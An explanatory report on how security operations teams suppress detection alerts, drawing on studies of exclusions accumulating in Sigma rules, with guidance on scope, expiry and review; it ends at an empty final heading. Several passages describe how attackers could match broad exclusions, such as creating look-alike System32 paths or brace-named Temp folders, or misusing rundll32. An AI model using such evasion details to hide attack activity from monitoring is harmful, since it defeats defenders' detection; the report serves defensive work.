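# Governing detection suppressions: scope, expiry, review and audit trails

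## What a detection suppression is and where it acts

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. Those machines produce far more log records than people can read, so the team relies on detection rules, which are standing queries that raise an alert when a record matches. A security information and event management system (SIEM) stores the logs and runs the rules. Many alerts concern harmless activity, and teams silence the repetitive ones. A suppression is any deliberate setting that prevents activity that matches a rule from reaching an analyst as an alert.

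A suppression hides the events that meet its conditions, which together are its scope, and an attacker's activity can meet the same conditions as harmless activity. A team can limit the danger by keeping the scope small, recording a justification (the reason for the suppression and the evidence that the activity is harmless) and setting an expiry, the date on which the suppression stops working unless someone renews it. It can also re-review its standing suppressions, the ones in force at a given moment, and keep an audit trail, a protected record of every change with its author, approver and reason. How well these measures work depends partly on where the suppression acts, because that determines what evidence remains for a later check.

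### From log record to alert

Sigma is a text format for detection rules that does not depend on any one SIEM; software translates each rule into the query language of the system that will run it. The SigmaHQ project publishes a large collection of such rules. One of them comes from frack113 (2022), in *Suspicious Execution of Powershell with Base64*, and looks for encoded commands in PowerShell, the scripting shell built into Windows. Base64 encoding turns a script into a string that nobody can read at sight. That suits attackers, though ordinary administration software uses it too. Shortened, the core of the rule is this:

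```yaml
detection:
    selection:
        Image|endswith: '\powershell.exe'
        CommandLine|contains:
            - ' -enc '
            - ' -enco'
    filter_encoding:
        CommandLine|contains: ' -Encoding '
    filter_azure:
        ParentImage|contains: '\gc_worker.exe'
    condition: selection and not 1 of filter_*
```

When a server starts PowerShell with an encoded command, Windows records the new process's program (`Image`), its full command line (`CommandLine`) and the program that launched it (`ParentImage`). The SIEM compares this record with the selection. Both fields must match, but either of the two strings under `CommandLine` is enough. The SIEM then compares the record with the filters and, following the condition on the last line, raises an alert only if neither filter matches. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, a study of nine years of changes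 to the SigmaHQ rules, point out that such a rule evaluates each record on its own, so its text fully determines which records raise an alert. The platform then puts the alert in the analysts' queue and may start automated responses, such as running a playbook (a scripted series of steps) or isolating the machine from the network.

Each of the rule's two filters is an exclusion, a suppression written as a condition of the rule so that the rule does not match the named activity. `filter_encoding` corrects for an imprecise pattern, since the string ` -enco` is also the start of `-Encoding`, a harmless option that sets a text format. `filter_azure` excludes correct matches on encoded commands that a Microsoft configuration agent launches for its own purposes.

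Here, a false positive is any alert on activity that is not an attack, even when the rule correctly matched activity that has a legitimate business reason. Some sources separate these correct matches from false positives. Microsoft, for instance, gives analysts one label for false positives and another for "informational, expected activity", and warns that alerts of the second kind can still catch a real attacker later. A team that suppresses such alerts silences a working rule and may miss that attacker.

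### Why teams suppress alerts

SOCs rarely publish their alert data, but *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, covers 115 million network alerts from the SOC of a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. The alerts averaged 134,738 a day between April 2018 and August 2020. The average was 24,965 between December 2020 and July 2022, after the SOC had refined its rules and begun to block some traffic automatically. About 13,800 alerts a day still remained after the automatic blocking, for a team of nine.

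Yang and colleagues sorted the later period's 14.4 million alerts by cause. Successful attacks accounted for 1,114 of them, or 0.01 per cent, and failed attempts for 27 per cent. Another 49 per cent were "benign triggers", correct matches on activity with a business reason. The researchers could not explain the other 24 per cent. The figure for benign triggers is a minimum, because they counted only clear cases, and those took work to establish. For example, the most persistent "attacker" address in the data, active on 573 days, belonged to a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up and not documented.

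Dhananjeyan and Kumaran present the percentages alongside the full range of 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, but the percentages describe only the quieter period. More than a third of the benign triggers were notices of logging failures, unrelated to attacks. The data also cover only one research network, which is open to outside users by design, and include no alerts from software on the machines themselves, where a PowerShell rule would run. Interviews in *99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, still support the general picture, as SOC staff also attributed most of their false positives to legitimate behaviour that a rule had matched correctly.

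In November 2021, an intruder got into a database server at the Illinois centre at 03:42. The first alert came two minutes later, when the server began scanning outside machines, and an analyst cut the server off at 07:11. The intrusion produced 1,101 of that day's 17,839 alerts. The early hour may explain the delay as well as the volume of alerts does, but an analyst starting a shift had many unrelated alerts to sort through.

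Dhananjeyan and Kumaran explain why teams with a noisy rule tend to choose an exclusion over the alternatives. Analysts seldom have the authority to remove the software that causes the alerts. Rewriting the rule takes a lot of work and is often impossible because the log record contains nothing that separates the harmless case from the hostile one. Lowering the severity doesn't reduce the number of alerts, and deleting the rule removes its coverage. Excluding one known program takes little work and keeps the rest of the rule, so each exclusion is sensible on its own, whatever the combined effect of many exclusions.

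In an invented example, a company runs a rule that detects encoded PowerShell commands. The rule fires 400 times a week because a backup tool runs such commands on 12 servers under one service account (an account used by software rather than a person). At three minutes per alert, an analyst spends 20 hours a week on them. Such false positives are ordinary. Splunk's *Malicious PowerShell Process*, a published rule for the same behaviour, comes with a notice to expect them from legitimate scripts, administrators and applications. Elastic's *Tune detection rules* lists backup programs among the usual sources of noise, but also warns that exceptions to PowerShell rules can leave a real compromise undetected.

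### Where a team can silence an alert

There are six points at which the company could silence the backup tool.

| Where the alert stops | What remains | Automated responses to the match |
|---|---|---|
| A new condition in the rule | Source logs, while the team keeps them | None |
| A value added to an existing list | Source logs, while the team keeps them | None |
| A central filter over many rules | Source logs, while the team keeps them | None |
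| A block before publication | Source logs; in some products a labelled alert | None |
| Automatic closing or hiding | Usually the alert itself, out of the queue | Depends on the product |
| Disabling the rule | Source logs, while the team keeps them | None |

The simplest form of suppression is a new condition in the detection rule. In December 2022 Florian Roth, who maintains Sigma rules, added one to a rule that detects the deletion of important scheduled tasks in Windows. Upgrades of Microsoft's Defender antivirus remove and re-create Defender's own tasks, so each upgrade was raising alerts. Roth's filter drops any event in which the acting account's name ends in a dollar sign, which marks a machine account rather than a person's. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran call the fix proportionate, but the filter also applies to the tasks of System Restore and BitLocker disk encryption, which the same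 rule covers.

Some platforms write the condition for the analyst. Security Onion, a monitoring platform, appends the filter an analyst enters to the Sigma rule's original condition, so the analyst never edits the rule's own logic.

Adding a value to an existing list has the same effect and is harder to notice. In another change, from November 2021, Roth edited a rule on programs that read the memory of `lsass.exe`, the Windows process that holds login credentials. Roth added one line to the rule's existing list of programs to ignore, the path of the Windows program `taskhostw.exe`, which took the list from three entries to four. The condition and the number of filters stayed the same, so a comparison of the rule's structure before and after doesn't show the narrowing.

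The list can also sit outside the rule. In Microsoft Sentinel, a cloud SIEM, a rule can refer to a watchlist, which is a separate table of values such as trusted addresses. An analyst who adds an address to the watchlist changes what every rule using it reports, without editing the rules.

A central filter is meant to apply broadly. Version 2.0 of the Sigma specification, from August 2024, introduced filters as separate objects that apply one exclusion to many rules. On GitHub that summer, a user, jamesc-grafana (2024), asked the Sigma maintainers to let a filter cover every rule in a category, so that a single entry could exempt one automated Amazon cloud account from all of them. This would be convenient, but if someone stole that account, none of those rules would flag what they did with it.

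With any of these three kinds of exclusion, the platform never creates an alert. Elastic calls its version an exception. According to the company's *Reduce noise and false positives*, when an exception applies, no alert record exists and no action starts, so an investigator who later asks whether the event took place has only the source logs. Google's SecOps platform seems to work in much the same way. When ar3diu (2025), in *How do SIEM exclusions work?*, asked on Google's community forum whether an excluded event still leaves a detection behind, the accepted answer cited documentation that describes exclusions as keeping certain events from being evaluated at all.

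### Before publication and after it

Secureworks' Taegis XDR, a platform that the company's own analysts help monitor, silences alerts one step later. According to Secureworks' *Detection Suppression Rules*, Taegis applies suppressions while it is generating a detection (Secureworks' term for an alert), before it publishes the result to the analysts' dashboard. The company chose this timing so that an alert about to be suppressed could not trigger a playbook or host isolation. Taegis labels the detection as suppressed and leaves it off the default dashboard, but customers can still search for it, see which suppression caught it and attach it to a case. Secureworks' analysts do not triage it.

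Because suppressions act early, they cannot test fields that Taegis adds to a detection afterwards, such as the decoded form of a command line. A suppression for the backup tool could therefore test the encoded string but not the script inside it, which would show whether the command was really a backup.

Splunk Enterprise Security reverses this order. In its October 2024 guide to version 8.0, Splunk describes a suppression as a search filter over findings (again, roughly, alerts) that the system has already created and indexed. The filter removes them from the page where analysts work. Suppressed findings still count on two dashboards, one of which exists to audit suppressions, and a team can add them back to its summary figures to look for anything it missed. A separate setting, throttling, prevents the system from creating findings.

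Both products keep a record that an exclusion would not, but they differ in how suppression affects automated responses. Suppose an attacker steals the backup tool's account and runs an encoded command on one of the 12 servers, within the suppression's scope. An investigator could later find the event in either product. In Taegis, that detection would not have triggered isolation of the server. In Splunk, a response tied to the creation of the finding might have run, since the finding existed before the filter hid it. This isn't clear from Splunk's guide, so a team that relies on such responses should test it.

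Other products also act after the alert exists. Sentinel's automation rules can close an incident as soon as the system creates it, record a reason, and run a playbook. Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint, which monitors individual machines, can either resolve an alert automatically or hide it. Microsoft says that automatically resolved alerts stay in the resolved part of the queue and on the device's timeline, whereas hidden alerts disappear from the entire system. Some settings come from the vendor rather than the team that uses the product. Microsoft announced that a set of built-in tuning rules for Defender would become active by default on 18 February 2026. Some of these rules turn alerts into "behavior" records, which analysts can search but which never open an incident.

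Vendors' terms are a poor guide to what a feature does. Microsoft has renamed its "alert suppression" feature "alert tuning". Elastic uses "alert suppression" to mean grouping repeated alerts. The first alert appears as usual, and Elastic adds later matches for the same machine or user to it for a set time. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran use "suppression" only for changes to a rule's text, which this report calls exclusions. Elastic's "snooze" pauses notifications and automated responses but still shows analysts every alert, so it is not a suppression.

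Disabling the rule is the broadest option. An older edition of Elastic's tuning guide lists it for rules that rarely produce a useful alert because they match normal local behaviour. It would be a poor choice for the backup tool, because the company would stop detecting encoded PowerShell on every machine just to prevent alerts from 12 of them. The guide also suggests excluding the account from the original rule and running a copy of the rule, with a lower risk score, for that account alone. The account's activity then still produces alerts, but they stay out of the urgent queue.

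If a suppression leaves only source logs, a team can check what it hid only for as long as it keeps those logs. Yang and colleagues met this limit with grouped alerts. The Illinois centre's monitoring tool merged scanning alerts, so a scan of 200 machines became one alert without the list of machines, and only 7.5 million of the 14.4 million alerts in the later period identified a target. By matching the alerts against raw connection logs, the researchers raised the number of known targets from 18,115 to 69,356. They could not do the same for the earlier period because the centre could store those logs for only two years. Similarly, once the company deletes its process records, nobody can find out what else an exclusion for the backup tool hid.

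## How exclusions pile up when nothing removes them

The longer an exclusion stays in force, the more of the activity it hid is too old to be in a team's stored logs. Evidence on how long exclusions last is scarce because few organisations publish their detection rules, which would show attackers what defenders can and cannot see. SigmaHQ is an exception, with a public version history that goes back to December 2016 and records the date, author and often a reason for each change. In an August 2026 preprint, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran used nine years of that history to count how often maintainers added and withdrew exclusions.

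### How the study recognises an added exclusion

Nothing in a Sigma rule marks a change as an exclusion, so the researchers had to infer which changes were exclusions by comparing versions. They built on *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (Long and Evans, 2026), which traced 4,204 Sigma rules through every renaming and move up to April 2026. Maintainers had changed the detection logic of 2,355 of these rules, in a total of 8,234 revisions.

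Dhananjeyan and Kumaran first tried to find exclusions by comparing the structure of successive versions, but mostly found housekeeping, such as the removal of outdated syntax from the whole collection. Their final test counts the conditions that exclude events in each version, the values listed in those conditions, and the selection conditions, which describe what the rule looks for. It ignores selection conditions that match everything. A revision adds an exclusion if the number of excluding conditions rises, or if that number stays the same and the number of excluded values rises. It withdraws an exclusion if the reverse happens. In either case, the number of selection conditions must not rise.

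The table applies the test to four real revisions, including two by Florian Roth that appeared earlier.

| Revision | Excluding conditions | Excluded values | Selection conditions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine accounts excluded from the scheduled-task rule | +1 | +1 | No change | Exclusion added |
| `taskhostw.exe` added to a list in the `lsass.exe` rule | No change | +1 | No change | Exclusion added |
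| Notepad++ updater excluded, with a new selection condition that matches any command line | +1 | +1 | No change that counts | Exclusion added |
| New event type in a rule on Windows account history, with a filter for empty fields | +1 | Rise | Rise | Wider coverage with a guard |

The rule in the last row began to match events it had not matched before, and the filter only made the new coverage usable. A test that checked only exclusions would have classified this change as a narrowing, so the test also checks selection conditions.

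The test has a similar weakness that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran do not discuss. It counts individual values among the exclusions but not among the selection conditions. Long and Evans describe a rule that detects renamed copies of sensitive Windows programs. In one revision, its maintainers added `pwsh.dll`, a name that identifies newer versions of PowerShell, to the names the rule looks for, and the ordinary `pwsh.exe` to the files it ignores. The revision extended the rule to one more program, but the published definition still counts it as an added exclusion because the number of conditions stayed the same and the list of excluded values grew.

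Dhananjeyan and Kumaran identify three kinds of change that their test misclassifies, and argue that all three make the build-up look smaller than it is. For example, when a maintainer replaces two named programs with a wildcard for a whole directory, the test records a withdrawal even though the rule now ignores more. They therefore describe their results as lower bounds. In the PowerShell example, however, the test makes the build-up look larger than it is, so the results are better read as estimates.

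### How far to trust the test

The first author checked the test by labelling 120 revisions by hand, with the maintainers' commit messages hidden. Of the revisions the test had flagged, 58 were clear enough to judge, and 48 of those did add an exclusion, a precision of 0.828 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.711 to 0.904).

Recall, the share of real additions that the test found, was about 0.911, but this figure is much less secure. It rests on 35 revisions that the test had not flagged and that the author could judge. Thirteen of them represent a group of 5,861 revisions in which the test detected no change to the exclusions. None of the 13 was a missed exclusion, so the estimate for the whole group is also zero. One miss among the 13 would have implied about 450 in the group and lowered recall to roughly 0.70. Misses should be rare where the exclusions look unchanged, but 13 cases are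 too few to establish that.

There was also only one rater, who could not decide 27 of the 120 cases and discussed 15 with an AI assistant. The sample was not wholly separate from the design of the test, because it includes the Notepad++ revision that illustrates one of the refinements, and the researchers rescored the sample after refining the test. A second rater working on fresh revisions would be a better check, and the researchers call a second rater the most valuable possible addition.

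### Additions against withdrawals

The test found 1,642 exclusions added and 304 withdrawn, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Maintainers changed the exclusions of 559 rules. By the end, 481 of these rules were narrower than at the start, 37 were wider and 41 had no net change, which is 13 narrower rules for every wider one.

Errors in the test could shift these ratios but are unlikely to reverse them. At the measured precision, about 1,359 of the additions are real. Even if all 304 withdrawals are real, that is about 4.5 additions per withdrawal, not counting any additions the test missed. The researchers also removed the 20 busiest days, in case a few bulk edits had produced the result, and the ratio fell only to 4.9 to 1.

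Exclusions increased partly because the collection grew over the same period, but the net number added per rule also rose, from under 0.1 in the early years to about 0.57 in 2026. The additions are unevenly spread. They all fall on 524 rules, and 86 of those received five or more. The median rule was 492 days old when it gained an exclusion, well past the first weeks when a maintainer might expect to adjust it.

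In 503 of the additions (31 per cent), a maintainer extended a list already in the rule, as Roth did with `taskhostw.exe`. A tool that tracks exclusions therefore has to compare the listed values as well as the rules' structure, in Sigma and any other format that allows lists.

### How long an exclusion lasts

Averaging the lifetimes of removed exclusions gives a misleading estimate of how long exclusions last, because it omits those still in force, which include many of the oldest. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends with most of its patients still alive. Survival analysis handles this by following every case from its start and treating each unfinished case as having lasted at least as long as it has been observed.

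Suppose a team adds ten exclusions and removes one within a year of adding it, so 90 per cent last the first year. Three of the remaining nine are only a year old when the study ends, so their second year is unobserved. The team removes one of the other six during its second year, so five-sixths of them last that year. Multiplying 0.90 by 0.83 gives an estimate that 75 per cent of exclusions last two years. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran used the Kaplan–Meier method, which does this multiplication each time an exclusion is removed.

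Of the 1,642 exclusions added, 1,584 had a measurable duration. Maintainers had removed 203 of these by April 2026, and the other 1,381 were still in force. An estimated 96.6 per cent of exclusions remain in force after one month, 93.3 per cent after six months, 89.9 per cent after a year and 86.7 per cent after three years. The median lifetime cannot be estimated because this share never falls to half. Even if maintainers had removed the other 58 exclusions immediately, 84 per cent of all the exclusions added would still have been in force in April 2026.

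One rule in the study detects programs that load `vss_ps.dll`, a library for managing Windows shadow copies. Backup software uses these copies, and ransomware often tampers with them just before it encrypts a disk. Maintainers added 27 exclusions to the rule over its history, and 24 were still in force in April 2026. They had only respelled the other three. In October 2022, they added an exclusion for everything under the Program Files directory, with a comment asking users to replace it with the specific applications they run. The exclusion remained three and a half years later, and every organisation that copies the rule unchanged inherits it.

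The survival figures depend on how the researchers identify removals. They record one when the rule's counts of excluding conditions and excluded values both fall back to their levels before the exclusion was added. True persistence could be higher or lower than they report. Removing a different exclusion can produce the same fall, so some recorded removals may be false. The researchers conclude from this that true persistence can only be higher, but they also miss removals when a maintainer swaps one exclusion for another in a single edit, because the counts don't change.

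The method can also record the wrong removal. Suppose a maintainer adds exclusion A, later adds exclusion B, and then removes A. The counts return to their level just before B was added, so the method records that B was removed and A remains. It therefore records B's lifetime, which is shorter than A's. This weakens the study's finding that 52 per cent of removals came within six months and 76 per cent within a year.

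Exclusions may also survive because maintainers stopped editing the rules that contain them. According to Long and Evans, changes to Sigma's detection logic peaked around 2022, then dropped sharply. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that 58 per cent of the added exclusions date from October 2021 to January 2023, so much of their follow-up covers a period with fewer changes. They do not measure how long other parts of a rule last, so it is unclear whether exclusions are unusually durable or Sigma rules in general rarely change. In both cases, the exclusions remain in force for organisations that run the rules.

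### Quick reversals and rules that do not settle

The earlier figure from Long and Evans, a median restoration time of 114.5 hours (less than five days) for changes to Sigma rules, is compatible with exclusions piling up because it covers only changes that a maintainer reversed in the very next revision. They looked for three consecutive versions of a rule in which the third had the same structure as the first, and measured how long the middle version had lasted. A change that nobody reversed has no restoration time, so it cannot affect the median, however long it stands.

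Such reversals occurred in only 216 of the 2,355 Sigma rules whose logic changed, and they can involve any structural change, not just an exclusion. In Splunk's public rules, which Long and Evans also studied, one rule on Amazon cloud access keys went through nine reversals. Its maintainers switched between two names for the same field, then between two ways of writing the same condition, and later corrected what looks like a typo. The 114.5 hours mostly reflect how quickly maintainers undo recent changes, so exclusions could still last for years.

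Long and Evans's main finding is that many rules never settle into a final form. They had OpenAI's language model GPT-5 label each revision as expanding coverage, reducing false positives, doing both, or unclear. Among the 1,245 Sigma rules with at least two revisions that the model could label, 56 per cent switched between expanding coverage and reducing false positives. The direction changed at least twice in 344 rules, and 201 of those were still going back and forth when the data ended.

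These labels should be treated with some caution. In over 99 per cent of Sigma cases, GPT-5 agreed with the researchers' structural comparison on whether the logic had changed, but this does not show that it gave the right reason for a change.

A rule that is alternately widened and narrowed can still collect exclusions steadily, because a maintainer can widen it by adding something new to look for while leaving the old exclusions in place. The rule on renamed programs grew this way, often gaining new targets and new exclusions in the same revision. Maintainers also appear to respond quickly to false positives. In Sigma, the median gap between consecutive reductions of false positives was 32 days, compared with 125 days between consecutive expansions.

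### Why exclusions stay

According to Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, exclusions pile up because they stop the alerts that could lead someone to reconsider them. Analysts usually reconsider a rule because it has raised an alert. They investigate, decide whether the alert was useful, and may then change the rule. With an exclusion in place, the rest of the rule keeps working, so the rule appears to be fine. If the company with the noisy backup tool replaces that tool next year, no alert will prompt anyone to remove the exclusion, and none will appear if an attacker starts using the old service account on one of the 12 servers.

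This is a plausible inference, but the researchers did not observe anyone deciding whether to keep an exclusion, and they say they have not measured the cause. They note that removals cluster in the first months, which is consistent with people removing an exclusion only while they still remember it. The same pattern would appear if maintainers caught their mistakes early and the remaining exclusions were correct. For example, Defender upgrades may still delete and re-create Defender's scheduled tasks, in which case Roth's 2022 filter is still needed. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran accept that they cannot tell which exclusions are wrong, because that depends on the network where the rule runs.

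Exclusions could also pile up just because they are easier to add than to remove. Many Sigma rules end in a condition such as `not 1 of filter_*`, so a maintainer can add a filter without editing anything else. To remove one safely, the maintainer has to know what it was for, whether that software still behaves the same way, and whether anyone now relies on the alerts staying suppressed. Usually nobody is responsible for this work, although someone is responsible for adding the exclusion when the noise appears.

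Comparing exclusions with suppressions that keep a searchable record, like those in Splunk Enterprise Security, could separate these explanations. If teams removed those suppressions no sooner than exclusions, the missing alerts would probably not be the main cause.

The study's other support for the explanation is weak. Sigma rules are labelled with techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Some techniques have only one rule in the collection, so if an exclusion on that rule hides an attack, there is no second rule for the technique to catch it. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran reasoned that maintainers who weighed the consequences would revisit these exclusions sooner. They found no sign of this (p = 0.49; chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about half the time). They conclude that nothing in the process takes account of consequences.

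The data cannot support that conclusion. Only 71 exclusions sat on the sole rule for a technique, and maintainers had removed 8 of them (11 per cent), compared with 175 of the 1,268 exclusions on rules with other coverage (14 per cent). With so few removals in the smaller group, a standard approximation suggests that the comparison would reliably detect a difference only if one group's removal rate were about two and a half times the other's. Maintainers could therefore be paying a fair amount of attention to coverage without this comparison detecting it. The researchers report the same null result in three runs on successively larger samples, but these are not independent confirmation because all three drew on the same collection. In addition, rule authors assign the labels without any check, and the study used the coverage that existed in 2026, which may differ from what a maintainer saw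 when deciding.

### What happens inside working SOCs

Unlike a SOC team, SigmaHQ's maintainers respond to reports from many organisations and do not tune the rules for any one network. The study leaves out the exclusions that organisations add to their own copies, and may miss those in the central filters that Sigma introduced in 2024. A SOC team could be better at removing old exclusions, since it knows when it retires a backup tool, or worse, since it has a queue of alerts to clear every day.

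For *Alert Alchemy*, Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 people at nine organisations who write or manage rules for detecting attacks in network traffic. All 17 judged a rule by how many alerts it raised, and 16 mentioned its false positives. Only three named missed attacks as a main concern. Rule writers seldom heard what analysts had learned from alerts, except when a rule flooded the SOC. They got almost no feedback about missed attacks, because a SOC often can't tell that it missed one.

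This fits the idea that people notice noise but not silence, though it is not direct evidence about exclusions. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran say these interviews established that teams routinely add exclusions and rarely revisit them, but Vermeer and colleagues do not report how often anyone revisited an exclusion.

Some of these teams silenced noise by disabling whole rules, which hides far more than an exclusion does. Seven of the 17 interviewees worked at a single security company, and one of them described a vendor's rule that raised an alert whenever a machine used SMB1, an outdated Windows file-sharing protocol. Many companies still used SMB1 legitimately, and the rule overwhelmed the security company's systems. Teams that buy rules tend to switch off the noisy ones, because the vendor's next update would overwrite any edits. At another provider, staff disabled rules that caused floods of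 alerts and accepted the loss of coverage. In such places, disabled rules may pile up instead of exclusions.

Interviewees most often asked for better documentation of rules, including past actions and the history of changes, though only six of the 17 raised it. Without that history, someone who finds an old exclusion has little way to learn why it exists.

Among the seven organisations that aimed to cover the threats to a particular network, five removed old rules once the client no longer needed them, for instance after it had updated all its copies of a program. Vermeer and colleagues suggest that this was feasible because the rulesets were small, since someone has to assess each rule by hand before removing it. *Ruling the Rules* (2022), an earlier study by Vermeer, van Eeten and a third colleague, found that staff at a security provider never modified most network rules and deleted only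 a fraction, apart from periodic purges of some rulesets. Both results concern whole rules, so they provide little evidence of how long an exclusion inside a rule survives. But they suggest that old material is removed when the collection is small enough to check or when someone sets out to purge it.

### The same pattern in software development

Programmers also suppress warnings from static analysis tools, which read source code and flag likely mistakes. A programmer who disagrees with a warning can add a comment that tells the tool to ignore that kind of warning. Hu, Wang and colleagues followed these comments through the histories of ten Python projects in *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (2025). The number of comments tended to keep rising. Programmers either removed a comment within a few months or left it in place for a long time, much as maintainers seem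 to have done with Sigma exclusions.

Unlike Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, Hu and colleagues could also check whether each suppression still had any effect, and they found that 50.8 per cent did not hide a single warning. In a simple case, a programmer silences a warning about a badly formed name, later corrects the name, and leaves the suppression comment behind. Detection exclusions may go stale in the same way, but the Sigma history contains no logs, so it cannot show how many of its exclusions still match anything. A SOC could check its own exclusions by running its rules over stored logs with the exclusions switched off.

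The comparison has limits, because programmers often silence a tool for reasons other than false positives. In *Quieting the Static*, Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023) found that false positives accounted for only a minor share of suppressed warnings, and that many suppressions put off work the code needed. Hu and colleagues, however, found that common reasons included false positives, unclear warning messages and poorly configured tools.

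A suppression that hides nothing today can still hide new warnings later. Hu and colleagues examined 1,537 suppression histories and found 59 cases in which a comment hid warnings that first appeared after a programmer had written it, at least 184 warnings in all. Six of those comments had hidden nothing until the new warnings appeared.

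## Scope: limiting what a suppression hides

A suppression can stay in force for years, and nobody can foresee everything that will match its conditions in that time, but its author can limit what it hides. Scope has five dimensions: rules, machines, accounts, values in the log record and time period. If the author leaves a dimension open, the suppression covers all of it. For example, if the company with the noisy backup tool specifies only the tool's service account in an exclusion, the exclusion covers that account on every machine, at any hour, whatever program it runs.

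Public rules narrow their exclusions mostly by values in the record. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran sorted the 3,606 conditions in the exclusions they found, and 86 per cent tested details of processes, files or the Windows registry. Another 10 per cent tested network details such as addresses, and accounts made up only part of the rest. Maintainers of public rules have little choice, because they don't know what each organisation calls its servers and accounts. A SOC that knows those names can also limit an exclusion to specific servers or accounts.

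### How conditions combine

Suppose that the backup tool has a background service, `bkagent.exe`, which starts a small launcher, `bkrun.exe`, which in turn starts PowerShell. Suppose also that the company's monitoring software records who signed the launcher and which program started it. In Sigma's style, with some invented field names, a narrow exclusion might look like this:

```yaml
filter_backup:
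    ParentImage: 'C:\Program Files\Bkup\bkrun.exe'
    ParentSigner: 'Bkup Software Ltd'
    GrandparentImage: 'C:\Program Files\Bkup\bkagent.exe'
    User: 'CORP\svc-backup'
    Computer:
        - 'SRV-01'
        - 'SRV-02'
        # and ten more servers
```

As in the earlier PowerShell rule, Sigma joins the fields with AND and the values in a list with OR. Adding a sixth field can therefore only narrow the exclusion, while adding a server under `Computer` widens it. An analyst who thinks of both edits as "adding detail" can easily widen an exclusion by mistake. Google Cloud's *Configure rule exclusions* describes the same AND/OR logic for Google SecOps.

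An exclusion with two lists covers every combination of their values. If the company moves SRV-12 to a second backup account and adds that account under `User`, the exclusion will cover either account on any of the 12 servers. That makes 24 combinations, although the company uses only 12. Two separate exclusions, one for each account and its own servers, would avoid this. They are also the simplest option on Google's platform, which rejects queries that join groups of AND conditions with OR, according to Google Cloud's *Manage rule exclusions*.

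Some conditions do not narrow a suppression's scope. Google requires every exclusion to have a main query, even when the conditions that matter are in a separate set of filters. In that case, its documentation suggests a query that matches any machine name. If someone later deleted the filters, the remaining query would suppress every detection from the rules it applied to.

### How broad the value is, and who can match it

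A single condition can also be tight or loose depending on its value. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran examined 5,336 path values in the exclusions that Sigma maintainers had added. They asked whether each value named a specific file or covered a whole directory or wildcard pattern, and what an attacker would have to do to match it. Matching some values requires privileged access, such as an administrator's right to write to a protected system folder, while any ordinary user can match the others by choosing a file name or location.

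| | Names a specific file | Covers a directory tree or wildcard pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Free to match | 50.5% | 12.3% |
| Requires privileged access | 18.4% | 13.3% |

The remaining 5.5 per cent fall outside the grid, partly because they name places, such as registry keys, that belong in neither row.

Florian Roth's exclusion for `C:\WINDOWS\system32\taskhostw.exe` is specific, and only a privileged user can put a program at that path. Many exclusions that look equally safe specify only how a path ends, so matching them doesn't require privileged access. For example, an exclusion for any path ending in `\Windows\System32\csrss.exe` is meant for a core Windows process, but an ordinary user can create folders with those names inside their home folder and save any program there as `csrss.exe`.

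One broad value that an attacker could probably match easily appears in Detection.FYI's *Suspicious Volume Shadow Copy Vssapi.dll Load*, a copy of a Sigma rule about a Windows library for managing shadow copies. To allow for installers, the rule excludes every program whose path starts with `C:\Windows\Temp\{`. By default, Windows lets ordinary users create folders in that Temp directory, so an attacker would only need to run a program from a folder there whose name begins with a brace.

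The grid is as useful for writing new exclusions as it is for deciding which existing ones to review first. In one revision that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran examined, a maintainer started with five bare file names, including `chrome.exe` and `firefox.exe`, then replaced three with full paths and removed the other two. The edit took little work and made the remaining exclusions much harder to abuse.

Attackers write their own commands, so requiring a full path does not help when an exclusion tests the text of a command. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran therefore left another 1,573 values, from fields such as command lines and registry data, out of the grid. Half of the command-line values were 19 characters or shorter, and a fifth had fewer than eight. A short value can still be precise. For example, if a rule looks for a command written without a space, a short exclusion for the same command with a space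 hides only that form.

### The vss_ps.dll placeholder

The rule on `vss_ps.dll`, the shadow-copy library that both backup software and ransomware load, shows how a broad exclusion can outlast its author's intentions. The rule comes from Neis (2021), in *Suspicious Volume Shadow Copy VSS_PS.dll Load*. For its first 15 months, every exclusion in it named a particular program. Then the October 2022 revision that excluded Program Files added three directory trees at once. Shortened, two of the rule's current filters read:

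```yaml
filter_legit:
    Image|startswith: 'C:\Windows\'
    Image|endswith:
        - '\dllhost.exe'
        - '\rundll32.exe'
        # and 16 more names
filter_programfiles:
    Image|startswith:
        - 'C:\Program Files\'
        - 'C:\Program Files (x86)\'
```

Excluding the `C:\Windows\` tree does little harm, because the rule also requires a match on a list of 18 names. The two Program Files trees have no such condition, so the rule excludes every program in the folders where Windows applications are normally installed. The company in the example could replace this placeholder with the path of its own backup program in a minute, as the maintainers request in their comment.

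The related rule on `vssapi.dll`, edited as recently as October 2025, has the same comment. So does Detection.FYI's *Potentially Suspicious Volume Shadow Copy Vsstrace.dll Load*, which covers a third shadow-copy library.

The software vendor ManageEngine includes a version of Neis's rule in its own library. Its published criteria exclude both Program Files folders in full but omit the comment, so customers can't tell from them that the exclusion was meant to be temporary. ManageEngine's list of Windows programs to ignore also contains `vssadmin.exe`, which is absent from the Sigma version of March 2024. This is the standard Windows tool for managing shadow copies, and ransomware often uses it to delete them. ManageEngine's rule will miss such a deletion, though another rule may well catch it by its command line.

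Dhananjeyan and Kumaran classified each value separately, so they counted `\dllhost.exe` as a value anyone can match, even though Neis's rule accepts it only under `C:\Windows\`, where ordinary users can write in just a few places. They acknowledge this problem for the `vss_ps.dll` rule but do not estimate how many other values it affects. The share of exclusions that anyone can match is therefore probably lower than the 62.8 per cent in the top row of the grid.

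The other weakness makes some exclusions look safer than they are. The cost test considers who could put a program at the excluded path, but attackers can also misuse a program that is already there. `rundll32.exe`, which is part of Windows, runs code from whatever library the user gives it. An attacker can use it to load `vss_ps.dll` and meet the exclusion without writing a file under `C:\Windows\`. An attacker could misuse a script interpreter installed in Program Files in the same way. The study observed no attackers, so it does not show that anyone has done this.

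### Three exclusions for the backup tool

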